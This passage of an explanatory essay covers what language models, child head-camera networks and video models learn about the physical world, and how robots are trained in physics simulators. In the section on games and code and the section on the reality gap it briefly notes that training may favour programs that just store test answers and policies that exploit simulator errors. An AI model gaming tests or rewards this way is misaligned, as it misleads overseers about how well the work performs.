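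The models had still learned something about bodies. GPT-4's ratings for hand and arm movement had a correlation of 0.66 with people's, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same ranking. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models may be weaker on movement because people describe movements less often, or because concepts of movement depend more on having a body. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, and more text would help only with the first.

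GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were trained on text alone. Xu and colleagues found that the image-trained models improved most on features that people associate with sight. The strength of that association accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 26% between PaLM 2 and Gemini. Ratings for touch benefited too, which makes sense because people can usually see what they can touch. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides images, and OpenAI hasn't published the details, so images may explain less of the improvement than the 70% suggests.

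Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, compared GPT-4 with GPT-4o, a model of probably similar size that could also handle sound and video. Both models rated 3,611 words on the same six senses, but not on movement. GPT-4o's ratings were slightly further from people's overall. On sight, its ratings had a correlation of 0.44 with people's, compared with 0.69 for GPT-4 and 0.70 between two groups of people. Both models had already trained on images, so this doesn't contradict Xu and colleagues, but it does mean that adding more kinds of recording won't necessarily make a model's ratings more like people's.

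Both models mistakenly rated "nostril" high for smell, though people don't normally smell a nostril, and "clothier" high for touch, because clothiers handle fabric. They also gave "wheat" a weak taste, while people gave it a strong one, apparently thinking of bread. Lee and colleagues think that the models rely on definitions and loosely related words, while people draw on what they have eaten and handled. The salep method would produce this kind of error, since "nostril" and "smell" do appear together.

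Large chatbots are difficult to use as evidence of what models learn from text, because their makers may have trained them on almost anything. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, avoided this problem with an older and much simpler method. They collected ratings from 378 native Mandarin speakers and took ready-made word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise which words each word tends to appear near in written Chinese. They fitted a simple formula to predict the ratings from these numbers using nine tenths of the words, then tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating the process until every word had been tested.

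The formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.62 with human ratings, ranging from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for sight. On a scale from 0 to 5, people rated "breakfast" 3.6 for sight and 4.5 for taste, while the formula predicted 3.3 and 3.0 respectively. Its prediction of 1.0 for movement of the legs and feet was almost exactly right. Because the formula needed human ratings to learn from, the experiment shows that the information is present in text, but not that a system with only text could use it.

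All three studies find that text carries a lot of information about the senses, but more about some than others. In Lee and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's correlations with people were lowest for taste and smell, and taste came last in the Chinese study. The human ratings are part of the reason. Two groups of English speakers agreed with each other about taste no better than GPT-4 agreed with them. In the Chinese ratings, more than 80% of words scored below 1 for taste and for smell, which leaves little difference between words to rank.

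The two studies' results differ more on movement. The chatbots tested by Xu and colleagues did worst on it, but in the Chinese study every kind of movement did better than taste. The most likely explanation is that the formula in the Chinese study was guided by human ratings and the chatbots weren't. If so, text contains more information about movement than the 2023 chatbots' answers showed.

Newer models have narrowed the gap between their ratings and people's. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and found that larger models did better. Across 14 kinds of rating for 751 nouns, the best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.89 between people.

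Models matched people much less closely when they weren't told what to rate. When people list whatever comes to mind for an abstract word such as "justice", the mix of bodily, emotional, social and purely verbal associations is very consistent from one group to another, with an estimated correlation of 0.97. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37. The models produced too many verbal associations and too few emotions and inner states, and they resembled each other more than they resembled people. Larger models were no more human-like. Part of the gap may arise because companies train chatbots to answer helpfully, which could push them towards definitions. But the results do suggest that a high score on ratings shows what a model can report when asked, not what it normally uses.

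Chlapanis and colleagues also looked inside Google's open Gemma models and found internal features that rose and fell with people's ratings of sensory and social content. When they artificially strengthened such a feature, the model listed more properties of the matching kind. The information is therefore in the model's internal states as well as its answers, which partly meets Piantadosi and Hill's demand that researchers look for meaning in those states.

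### One child's camera

Children learn the word "ball" by hearing it while looking at a room that may or may not have a ball in it. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University asked how much a neural network could learn from that kind of experience. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, along with transcripts of what people said to him.

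Two networks learned together, as Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, describe. One turned a video frame into a list of numbers, $v_i$, and the other turned the words spoken at about that moment into another list, $u_i$. Training pulled the lists for a real pair together and pushed mismatched pairs apart by reducing

$L = -\dfrac{1}{N}\displaystyle\sum_{i} \log \dfrac{\exp(v_i \cdot u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(v_i \cdot u_j/\tau)}$

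along with a matching term for finding the right frame for each utterance. Here $v_i \cdot u_i$ measures how similar two lists are, $N$ is the number of pairs in a batch, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the formula distinguishes good matches from bad ones. If people say "ball" more often than chance when a ball is in view, the numbers for the word drift towards the numbers for balls. The network gets no other help in working out which object a word refers to.

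In a test that psychologists use with toddlers, the network had to pick which of four frames matched a word. It was right 61.6% of the time across 22 common categories, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on a huge number of captioned images from the web, scored only 66.7% on the same test. Some of the frames are ambiguous, especially for words such as "floor" and "hand", so 61.6% was closer to the practical limit than it looks.

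Vong and Lake then repeated the work with all three children in the collection, about 500 hours of video, using software to transcribe the speech. A network trained on entirely separate videos from the original child still scored 57.1%, so memorising scenes probably doesn't explain the result. Training on three and a half times as much data from that child raised the score only to 63.2%. On a new test with 41 categories, the best networks for the three children scored 51%, 49% and 43%. The parents of the child with the lowest score spent much of the recordings talking to each other about things that weren't in view.

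*Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) reports the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers's objection that networks like these train so differently from children that nobody should draw conclusions about children from them. He has a point, since Vong and Lake's networks could go through the data up to a hundred times, while a child lives through each event once. But the objection applies mainly to claims about how children learn. That is a separate question from whether recordings of a child's experience contain enough information to link words to things, which they do for common nouns.

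Later work has made modest gains on this kind of test. In *Objects Before Words*, Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) trained their network to follow whole objects through a clip, in case the object people mentioned wasn't visible at that moment. It scored 2.6 percentage points higher than Vong's model on a harder, 15-choice version of the test. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) used 138 of 478 available hours, partly because it left out clips in which another network rated the speech and pictures as unrelated, which is help that a baby doesn't get.

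The most demanding test so far comes from Meta. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 863 hours of video from 31 young children, then tested them on common and rare words, adjectives and grammar. Guessing would score 50% on this test. They also trained the same networks on other collections of roughly the same size. They scored each collection for alignment, meaning how easily CLIP could tell real pairs of picture and speech from shuffled ones, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete difference).

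| Training material | Alignment | Matching network | Captioning network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants' head cameras | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

The networks trained on the infants' video did barely better than guessing. This needn't contradict Vong's result, because 22 things that a child sees and hears about all the time are much easier to learn than a whole vocabulary. Lin and colleagues blame poor alignment, and an experiment supports them. When they attached the wrong captions to more and more of the photographs, scores fell steadily, reaching chance when every caption was wrong.

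The same experiment suggests that alignment explains only part of the difference. With three quarters of its captions shuffled, the matching network trained on photographs still scored 61.2%, well above the one trained on infants' video. Photographs also tend to be sharp and centered on their subject, whereas a baby's camera often points at the floor.

Children learn from scenes like these anyway. Lin and colleagues suggest several things their networks lacked, including a way to use gaze and pointing and to connect speech with events a few moments earlier or later. They also list action, meaning that children connect words with what they do and what happens as a result. The experiments don't show how much each would contribute.

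### Surprise at impossible events

Besides linking words to objects, babies learn from watching that things don't vanish when something hides them. To test this in babies who can't talk yet, psychologists show them an impossible event, such as a toy vanishing while behind a screen, and measure whether they look at it longer than at a possible one.

Quentin Garrido and colleagues adapted the method for networks in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025). They mainly tested V-JEPA, a Meta network that trains by filling in hidden parts of ordinary videos. V-JEPA predicts a compressed description of the hidden part, produced by a second network, rather than the missing pixels. It can therefore ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact glints on the surface of moving tea. Garrido's group played it pairs of clips, one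 possible and one impossible, and measured its prediction error as a form of surprise. V-JEPA was right if the impossible clip produced the larger error.

V-JEPA was right 98% of the time on a standard set of computer-generated clips. On a harder set filmed in a laboratory, it scored 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Networks that predicted pixels scored close to chance, as did chatbots that took in the clips and answered in words. About a week of video was enough to train a version of V-JEPA that beat chance. So a network can learn some basic physics from video without anyone programming it in, but the training objective makes a large difference.

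The 98% result did not hold up well on a harder test. In June 2025 Florian Bordes and colleagues, also at Meta, released *IntPhys 2*, which tests similar principles in more complicated artificial scenes. People got nearly everything right, while most of the video networks and chatbots of the time scored around chance. Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. More recent evidence on everyday footage is mixed at best. Lin and colleagues cite WearVQA, a 2026 benchmark of questions about scenes from wearable cameras, on which models answered 24% to 52% of the questions correctly.

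Detecting physically impossible events is also a limited ability. A network can detect that a cup has passed through a table without having learned how to put a cup down.

### Counting a child's bytes

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a co-author of Garrido's study, has argued that text will never be enough but that video might be. In 2024 he compared the data a language model trains on with the data that reaches a four-year-old's brain through the eyes. A large model of the time trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At two bytes each, that is $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes of text, which would take a person about 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day.

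A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 11 hours a day. LeCun took each eye's optic nerve to have a million fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second:

$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$

By this estimate, a child who can't read has already taken in more than fifty times as much data as the model's text contains, and far more than any chatbot has. The estimate also suggests that text provides relatively little data for learning about the world.

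The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the data rate assumed for each optic nerve fibre. In later talks LeCun used about one byte a second per fibre and a larger body of training text, which made the child's visual data and the model's text roughly equal, at around $10^{14}$ bytes each. Rough equality is still striking for a four-year-old, but it doesn't show that the child has had more data.

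A bigger problem is that most of those bytes are repetitive. A child looking at a kitchen wall gets nearly the same signal from one second to the next, whereas each new sentence in a book usually adds something. LeCun has answered that repetition is useful, because a network can learn by prediction only if one part of the data helps predict another. He is right that this makes data learnable, but it doesn't make the number of raw bytes a good measure of how much there is to learn.

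The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour, such as typing or solving puzzles, expresses only about 10 bits of information a second. Over 16,000 hours, that makes 72 million bytes, less than a hundred-thousandth of the text in LeCun's original comparison. This would be a bad estimate of what a child learns, since people take in much that doesn't affect their behaviour at the time. But the calculation can't settle much, since the total can be 72 million or a thousand trillion bytes depending on what one counts.

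Children who are born blind receive none of the visual data that LeCun measures, yet they learn to talk, find their way around and carry a cup. Their other senses help, but the huge number of bytes from the eyes evidently isn't necessary. Lin and colleagues' result suggests that it isn't enough either, since current methods learned almost no language from their 863 hours of video, about a twentieth of a four-year-old's waking life. LeCun would probably agree, since he has long argued that learning from video requires different networks, such as V-JEPA, and not just more video.

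### What a camera leaves out

Even an ideal learner could not reliably get some information from video, such as the force needed to lift an object. A travel mug with a lid might weigh 200 grams empty and 600 grams full, and look the same either way. Lifting it with an upward acceleration $a$ of 1 metre per second squared takes a force of $F = m(g + a)$, where $m$ is its mass and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. That is 2.2 newtons for the empty mug and 6.5 for the full one. If the lifter moves the mug the same way in both cases, its path on film is identical. The lifter's posture might hint at the weight, but a hint is a poor basis for a robot to produce the right force.

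Video also doesn't record touch. Someone holding a mug feels it begin to slip and tightens their fingers before anything visible happens. The video shows the mug staying in place, with almost no trace of the correction that kept it there.

Video also leaves out the actions themselves. It shows where a hand went and not what the muscles did to move it, and a person can make the same movement with a stiff arm or a relaxed one. This matters because a network that predicts film learns what usually happens next, averaged over whatever people usually do. In the notation of trial-and-error learning, it learns

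$p(s' \mid s) = \displaystyle\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s, a)$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is how often the people on film choose action $a$ in situation $s$, and $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is what then follows. To choose an action, a robot needs the last term on its own.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people hold a paper cup gently 99 times in 100 and squeeze it hard once. The cup buckles 1% of the time when held gently and 90% of the time when squeezed hard. On film it buckles in $0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.9$, or about 1.9%, of cases. If the film doesn't show how hard people grip, a network could predict that figure perfectly without having learned that squeezing is the cause, because the film would show the same rate if cups buckled 1.9% of the time regardless of grip. More film of the same kind would only make the 1.9% estimate more precise. To find the 90%, someone or something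 has to squeeze cups and record how hard, either with real cups or in a simulation that models paper cups accurately.

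## Training in physics simulators

In a physics simulator, a policy can squeeze a paper cup with any force, as many times as training requires. This practice is useful as long as the simulated cup buckles when a real one would. Engineers can match real behavior very closely for some tasks and hardly at all for others.

### From one moment to the next

A simulator stores the state of a scene, $s_t$, which includes the position and speed of everything in it. It combines this with the policy's action $a_t$ and a list of physical parameters $\xi$, such as masses and friction, and computes the state a moment later:

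$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, \xi)$

Suppose a robot pushes a 0.4-kilogram mug along a counter with a force of 2 newtons. The push alone would accelerate it at $F/m = 5$ metres per second squared, but friction reduces that by $\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. If $\mu$ is 0.3, the mug accelerates at $5 - 0.3 \times 9.8 = 2.06$ metres per second squared. A simulator using steps of a hundredth of a second adds 0.0206 metres per second to the mug's speed, moves the mug as far as it would travel in one step at the new speed, and repeats. After one second the simulated mug has slid about a metre. If the real counter has a $\mu$ of 0.4, the real mug slides only 54 centimetres, so an error of 0.1 in the friction coefficient nearly doubles the predicted distance.

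Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, used such a program to train a model racing car. They first recorded 36 minutes of a person driving the real car and adjusted the simulator's parameters until its predicted paths matched the recording. Then they ran 400 copies of the simulated car at once. Every twentieth of a second, the policy received each car's speed, its steering angle and the shape of the track ahead, and chose how to steer and accelerate. The reward was

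$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the car leaves the track} \\ d_t - d_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$

where $d_t$ is the distance the car has covered along the middle of the track. A car that left the track started again at a random point. After each batch of driving, the learning algorithm made actions more likely if they had led to more reward than expected, and less likely if they had led to less. Training took 120 million steps, which is equivalent to 69 days of continuous driving.

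The researchers then put the policy in the real car without further training. Its best lap of the 17-metre track took 5.56 seconds. An expert who had come fifth in a Polish indoor championship managed 5.85 seconds after two hours of practice. The policy had some advantages. A motion-capture system in the room measured the car's exact position, and the floor was more slippery than the carpet such racers are used to. The policy also raced on the only track it had trained on. Even so, nearly all of its driving experience was simulated.

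### Games and code

A simulator can only approximate how a car behaves, but it can reproduce Go exactly because the rules determine which position follows from each move. A policy trained in a program that applies those rules correctly therefore has no simulation errors to learn from. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and no human games, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and then won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

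When a language model writes a program and a computer runs it, the output is real, as the proof checker's verdicts were for AlphaProof. But the scoring can still go wrong. If the reward is for passing five tests, training may favour a program that just stores the five answers.

Simulated practice is as good as physical practice for learning to choose moves in Go, because a physical board would add nothing relevant. But to train a robot hand to place the stone, the simulator must also model the stone's weight, the friction of the fingertips and the lag in the motors, and it will get all of them slightly wrong.

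### The reality gap

The cost of those errors is the reality gap. If $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ are the total rewards that a policy $\pi$ can expect in simulation and in the real world, the gap is

$G(\pi) = J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, call the drop in a policy's performance between simulation and the real world the "performance gap". They reserve "reality gap" for the differences between the two environments that cause this drop. They make this distinction because a simulator can be wrong in many ways without hurting the policy's real-world performance, if the policy doesn't depend on the parts that are wrong. A policy may therefore work in the real world even though nobody can build a perfect simulator.

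Performance in a simulator also doesn't always carry over to the real world. Czechmanowski and colleagues trained two driving policies, one that controlled the motor by setting the wheel speed and one that set how quickly that speed changed. Both earned the same reward in simulation, but on the real track the first often ran more than 20 centimetres over the edge and couldn't finish ten laps without crashing. When the group left the lag of the steering and motor out of the simulator, the resulting policy steered too late, and its best lap took 6.43 seconds instead of 5.56.

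Reinforcement learning is especially good at finding such errors because it reinforces any behavior that earns reward. If simulated fingers can pass slightly into a mug and hold it in a way that no real fingers could, the policy may well learn that grip. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score very well in simulation by exploiting such errors and then behave dangerously on a real robot.

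*Physical AI* (2026) lists three sources of the gap besides wrong physics. Simulated sensors may differ from real ones; real depth cameras, for example, lose track of shiny and transparent surfaces. The simulator may leave out objects and situations that the robot will meet. Or the program may count something as a success that would fail in reality, such as a part that reaches the right depth in a socket but wouldn't stay there. Better physics would fix none of these, so engineers have to identify the problem before they change the simulator.

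### Randomised physics and its price

Engineers can measure the real machine and correct the simulator, but some error always remains. The usual answer is domain randomisation, which trains the policy in many slightly different worlds in the hope that it will treat the real one as just another variation. At the start of each run, as *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) describes, the program draws the physical parameters at random from a distribution $p(\xi)$. Training then looks for the policy with the highest reward averaged over all these worlds:

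$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[\, \mathbb{E}\left[\textstyle\sum_t r_t \,\middle|\, \pi, \xi\right] \right]$

Imagine a wheeled robot that has to take a bend with a radius of one metre. It skids if its speed exceeds $\sqrt{\mu g r}$, where $r$ is the radius. The engineers don't know how slippery the floor is, so they train with friction coefficients of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, all equally likely. The reward is the robot's speed in metres per second if it gets round, and zero if it skids. The policy can't tell which floor it is on, so it has to pick one speed for all three:

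| Speed | Reward at μ = 0.3 | Reward at μ = 0.5 | Reward at μ = 0.7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.71 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| 2.21 | 0 | 2.21 | 2.21 | 1.47 |
| 2.62 | 0 | 0 | 2.62 | 0.87 |

Training settles on a speed of 1.71. If the real floor has a friction coefficient of 0.5, the robot gets round safely but 23% slower than it could. If the engineers then measure the floor and narrow the range of coefficients to between 0.45 and 0.55, the best speed rises to 2.10, which is 5% below the limit.

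The result also depends on how often each floor appears. If the most slippery floor appears in a tenth of the runs and the other two appear equally often, a speed of 2.21 has the best average, at 1.99. The policy will then skid every time it runs on a slippery floor, because the objective rewards a good average and doesn't guarantee a good result in any particular world.

Real machines show the same trade-off. When Czechmanowski and colleagues varied tyre friction more widely in training, the car lapped more slowly but strayed off the track less. Varying everything, including the car's mass and weight distribution, made it slower still, and it strayed further than with friction alone. They chose to vary only friction, with a standard deviation of 2%. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025), a two-legged robot's forward speed typically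 differed from the commanded speed by 0.35 metres per second after training on narrow ranges, 0.20 on medium ones and 0.27 on wide ones.

Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, found that the range chosen for the randomized simulator parameters strongly affected how well policies worked on real robots. *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) reported that policies trained on parameters sampled evenly across their range gave unpredictable results on real robot arms.

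Wider ranges also make it less likely that any simulated world closely resembles the real one. If a simulator has ten uncertain parameters, and a random draw has one chance in ten of landing near the true value of each, all ten will land near their true values once in ten billion draws on average. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) uses similar reasoning to conclude that engineers need to know a lot about the real system before they choose the distribution. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, since a policy can often ignore parameters that barely affect its task. But the conclusion agrees with the advice in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) to measure what matters first and then randomise only around the remaining uncertainty.

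A policy loses less performance to caution if it can identify the conditions it is operating in. The racing policy had no memory of earlier moments, so it couldn't detect that the tyres were slipping more than usual and adjust. Aljalbout and colleagues describe rapid motor adaptation, a method in which a network learns in simulation to infer properties of the robot and its surroundings so that the policy can adjust its movements. In the example of the bend, such a robot could start slowly, detect that the floor grips well, and speed up.

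### Robots that walk, fly and turn a cube

Simulation has had its clearest success with walking. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes* (2021), Nikita Rudin and colleagues simulated thousands of copies of a four-legged robot on a single graphics processor, a chip that does many similar calculations at once. They trained a policy to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in about twenty, and it then worked on the real robot. Aljalbout and colleagues report that researchers have since used highly parallel simulation to train two-legged robots as well.

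Flying robots need faster reactions. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich raced a drone called Swift against three champion human pilots, and it won 15 of 25 races. Swift learned to fly in simulation, but the researchers also used recordings of real flights to correct the simulator's errors. Like the 36 minutes of driving that Czechmanowski's group used to improve its simulator, the real flights provided far less experience than the simulation.

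In 2019 OpenAI had a five-fingered robot hand turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, using a policy trained on the equivalent of roughly 13,000 years of simulated practice. An automatic form of domain randomisation varied the simulator's settings over wider ranges whenever the policy coped with the existing ranges. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, and the policy controlled the fingers. The hand finished 60% of the cubes that needed 15 turns and 20% of those that needed the maximum of 26.

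OpenAI decided in October 2020 to stop its robotics research because other approaches were bringing faster progress, according to a statement quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Disbands Its Robotics Research Team* (2021). VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* reports that OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba blamed a lack of data. In Oitzman (2021), *OpenAI abandons robotics research*, he says that he still believed in the approach and that the team had expected to "go very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning", but some components were missing.

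The shortage of data was probably a shortage of variety, since a simulator can produce as much data as the available computers allow. 13,000 years of practice with a cube contain very little about towels or teacups, and somebody had to build another simulation and design another reward for each new object and task. In VentureBeat's coverage of the closure, the games researcher Julian Togelius drew the opposite lesson. He thought real robots were the wrong place for a method that needs so many attempts, because they are slow and expensive and they break, and that "the future belongs to simulations". *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown* (Wodecki, 2024) reports that OpenAI was hiring for a robotics team again by 2024, this time to train models that take in images as well as text for its partners' robots.

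### Demonstrations that no person gave

More recent projects address the lack of variety by having software build the scenes and perform the tasks. The program places objects in a simulated room and stores their exact positions, so a planner can calculate, without any learning, how the robot arm should move to pick up a mug. The program records this movement along with images from simulated cameras. A policy then learns by imitation to produce the movement from the images, because a real robot won't have the objects' exact positions.

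Unlike the racing car, which learned by trial and error in its simulator, this policy learns from recordings of another system's competent behaviour. It could therefore have the same weakness as the passive Atari players, which had few examples of how bad moves end. Engineers can partly correct for this by deliberately recording mistakes. In *MolmoB0T* (2026), researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) added random errors to the planner's movements, had it try again after failed grasps, and made these second attempts three times as likely to come up in training.

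A robot-control policy called MolmoBot was trained on a collection of 1.7 million simulated demonstrations of tasks such as moving objects and opening doors, with no data from a real robot. In 120 real-world trials across four settings, it succeeded at picking up and placing objects 79.2% of the time. By comparison, π0.5, a robot foundation model (a large network trained on varied movement data) from Physical Intelligence, succeeded 39.2% of the time after learning from over 10,000 hours of real-world data.

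*MolmoB0T* attributes the difference to data, but its own results suggest that the design of the network also matters a great deal. The researchers trained a network with the same design as π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on their simulated data. It clearly beat π0 itself, which is good evidence for the data, but it reached only 46.5%, far below MolmoBot. The simulated data also came from a few kinds of task that the test resembled, whereas Physical Intelligence trains its models for a much wider range of work.

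MolmoBot did less well with doors. A version trained only to open them succeeded in 77.7% of simulated attempts. On real doors, it grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two. Faults in the robot's hardware contributed, and nine trials are very few, but one would expect a drop in a task that involves pulling against resistance.

Another large study used simulation for only the first stage of training. In *InternData-A1*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) generated 630,000 demonstrations, or 7,433 hours, of 70 tasks on four kinds of robot. Generating the whole collection would have cost under $1,900, or less than a third of a cent per demonstration, not counting the work of building the system. They trained a network of the π0 design on this collection and compared it with the official π0, which had learned from Physical Intelligence's private collection of real demonstrations.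 Both networks got further training on each test task before the comparison.

On 49 tasks in a simulator built by others, the network that had started with simulated data succeeded 60.0% of the time, π0 55.0%, and a network that had skipped the first stage 23.5%. In cluttered scenes, the success rates were 26.5%, 20.0% and 2.5%. On real robots, the simulated start gave slightly better results on five ordinary tasks and about equal results on four that needed more dexterity, such as folding clothes and zipping up a bag. Simulation therefore replaced the large real collection for general preparation, but the network still needed practice on the particular task.

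Tian and colleagues also tested whether simulation could replace that practice. For sorting rubbish and wiping a stain, 200 simulated demonstrations worked about as well as 200 real ones. For turning over packages and following spoken-style instructions about what to pick up, the network needed around 1,600 simulated demonstrations to match 200 real ones. At that price, eight simulated demonstrations still cost much less than one real one. Without any real demonstrations, real robots succeeded around 50% of the time or more on ten of the 70 tasks, and the study gives no such result for the other 60.

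The study also shows that networks with similar scores in simulation can perform very differently on real robots. A network trained on RoboCasa, an older simulated dataset, succeeded on 50.0% of the uncluttered simulated test tasks, ten percentage points below the one trained on InternData-A1. On real robots, it sorted rubbish successfully 23.3% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the InternData-A1 network, and passed a bottle 13.3% of the time, compared with 60.0%. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference to InternData-A1's more realistic images and larger amount of data.

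A smaller study from June 2026 illustrates how difficult training only in simulation can still be. In *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors*, Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) took a network that could already generate video and trained it to predict both the robot's next movements and what its cameras would see. They used about 800 simulated demonstrations of each of four tasks and no real ones. On a real arm, the network succeeded in an average of 35% of trials. In ten trials of each task, it lifted a banana five times, lifted a brick five times, opened a drawer twice and put a strawberry in a bowl twice.

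For comparison, the researchers trained a common kind of imitation policy on real demonstrations. Its success rate averaged 5% with 10 demonstrations per task and 25% with 50. This doesn't establish that simulated data is better, because the two systems had different designs and only one had first learned from a large amount of video. The difference between 35% and 25% is also only four successes in 40 trials, which could easily be luck. Wang and colleagues say that the real-data policies are only a reference for the cost of collecting demonstrations, and that they haven't tested which part of their system made the transfer work. They have shown that such a network can carry over from simulation to a real arm, though it failed in most trials.

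None of these systems learned from simulation alone, even when they used no data from real robots. MolmoBot and the π0-style networks began as models trained on images and text, and Wang's group began with a video model. MolmoBot's builders froze the part of the network that processes images so that it wouldn't adapt to the peculiarities of simulated pictures. These networks learned what a banana looks like from people's photographs and writing, then learned in simulation how to move an arm towards one.

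### Adding real demonstrations

If simulated demonstrations are plentiful but slightly wrong and real ones are accurate but scarce, it makes sense to use both. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, trained policies to reduce a weighted sum of two errors:

$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{sim}} + (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{real}}$

Here $L_{\text{sim}}$ and $L_{\text{real}}$ measure how badly the policy predicts the recorded movements in each collection, and $\alpha$ is the chance that a training example comes from simulation. The weighting matters because the collections differ greatly in size. One simulated collection in the study held 72,000 demonstrations, while the researchers recorded only 50 real ones for each kitchen task. If training pooled the two, fewer than one example in a thousand would be real, compared with one in ten when $\alpha$ is 0.9. *HyperSim* (2026)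 uses the same formula with $\alpha$ just below 1, so that a few real examples correct a policy that learns mostly in simulation.

Adding simulated data to real data raised real robots' success rates by an average of 38 percentage points, even where the simulated kitchens and objects differed noticeably from the real ones. The tasks included pouring, but the robot poured a ping-pong ball from its cup, and a ball is far easier to simulate than tea.

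More simulation doesn't help every policy. *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) compared different mixtures of real and simulated training data by testing policies on real robots. When the simulated share rose from half to five-sixths, one type of policy improved from 60% to 80% on one task and from 30% to 50% on another. A different type stayed at zero on both tasks with every mixture. Both tasks involved a lot of contact between the robot and objects, and extra simulated data couldn't make up for a learning method that didn't suit them.

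Real data doesn't always help either. *Zero-HLM* (2026) trained a humanoid robot to move around and handle objects. With 100 real demonstrations per task and 400 simulated ones, the average success rate was 46.7%. With 800 simulated ones, it was 53.3%, a difference of only four successes in 60 trials. On the one task where the researchers compared them, a policy trained on 800 simulated demonstrations and no real ones did better than either mixture. The researchers suspect that the real and simulated images still looked too different for the policy to combine them well.

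These results conflict less than they appear to, because Maddukuri's group measured the benefit of adding simulation to a small amount of real data, whereas *Zero-HLM* had a simulator good enough to train a policy by itself. Mixing seems to help most when neither source is sufficient alone, which is still usually the case. *InternVLA-A1* (2026), the next model from the InternData-A1 team, still combined that dataset with real robot data and human video.

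### Why legs are easier than laundry

A walking robot is well suited to training in a simulator. Its builders know the weight and shape of its parts, which are nearly rigid, and it touches its surroundings mainly with its feet. It can walk reasonably well using sensors in its joints and body, whose readings are easier to simulate than a camera's. If a foot lands slightly wrong, the next step can correct the error. The reward is simple to write, since it mostly measures speed and whether the robot is still upright.

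Handling objects depends much more on the details of contact than walking does. A small error in how a fingertip meets a mug can make a robot drop it, whereas a similar error in how a foot meets the floor makes the robot wobble. When fingers close on a mug, the contact area spreads under pressure and may switch between gripping and sliding. Simulators usually replace this with a few contact points and simplified rules for friction, because they would otherwise run too slowly. Aljalbout and colleagues list unstable grasps and forces that don't exist in reality among the consequences.

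Soft objects are harder to simulate than rigid ones because they change shape. Six numbers describe a rigid mug's position and orientation. If a simulator represents a towel as a grid of 30 by 30 points, it needs 2,700 numbers for the position alone, and the towel can fold in a vast number of ways. A cable can tangle with itself. Food is harder still, because a knife permanently changes a tomato's shape, and two tomatoes that look alike may differ in firmness. Liquids are difficult for similar reasons, though rough physics may be good enough for some tasks, such as pouring slowly into a wide bowl.

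Sensing is also harder. The hand often hides the contact from the camera, so the robot would benefit from touch. But simulators tend to idealise touch sensors, and a policy that learns to rely on them may fail on a real robot.

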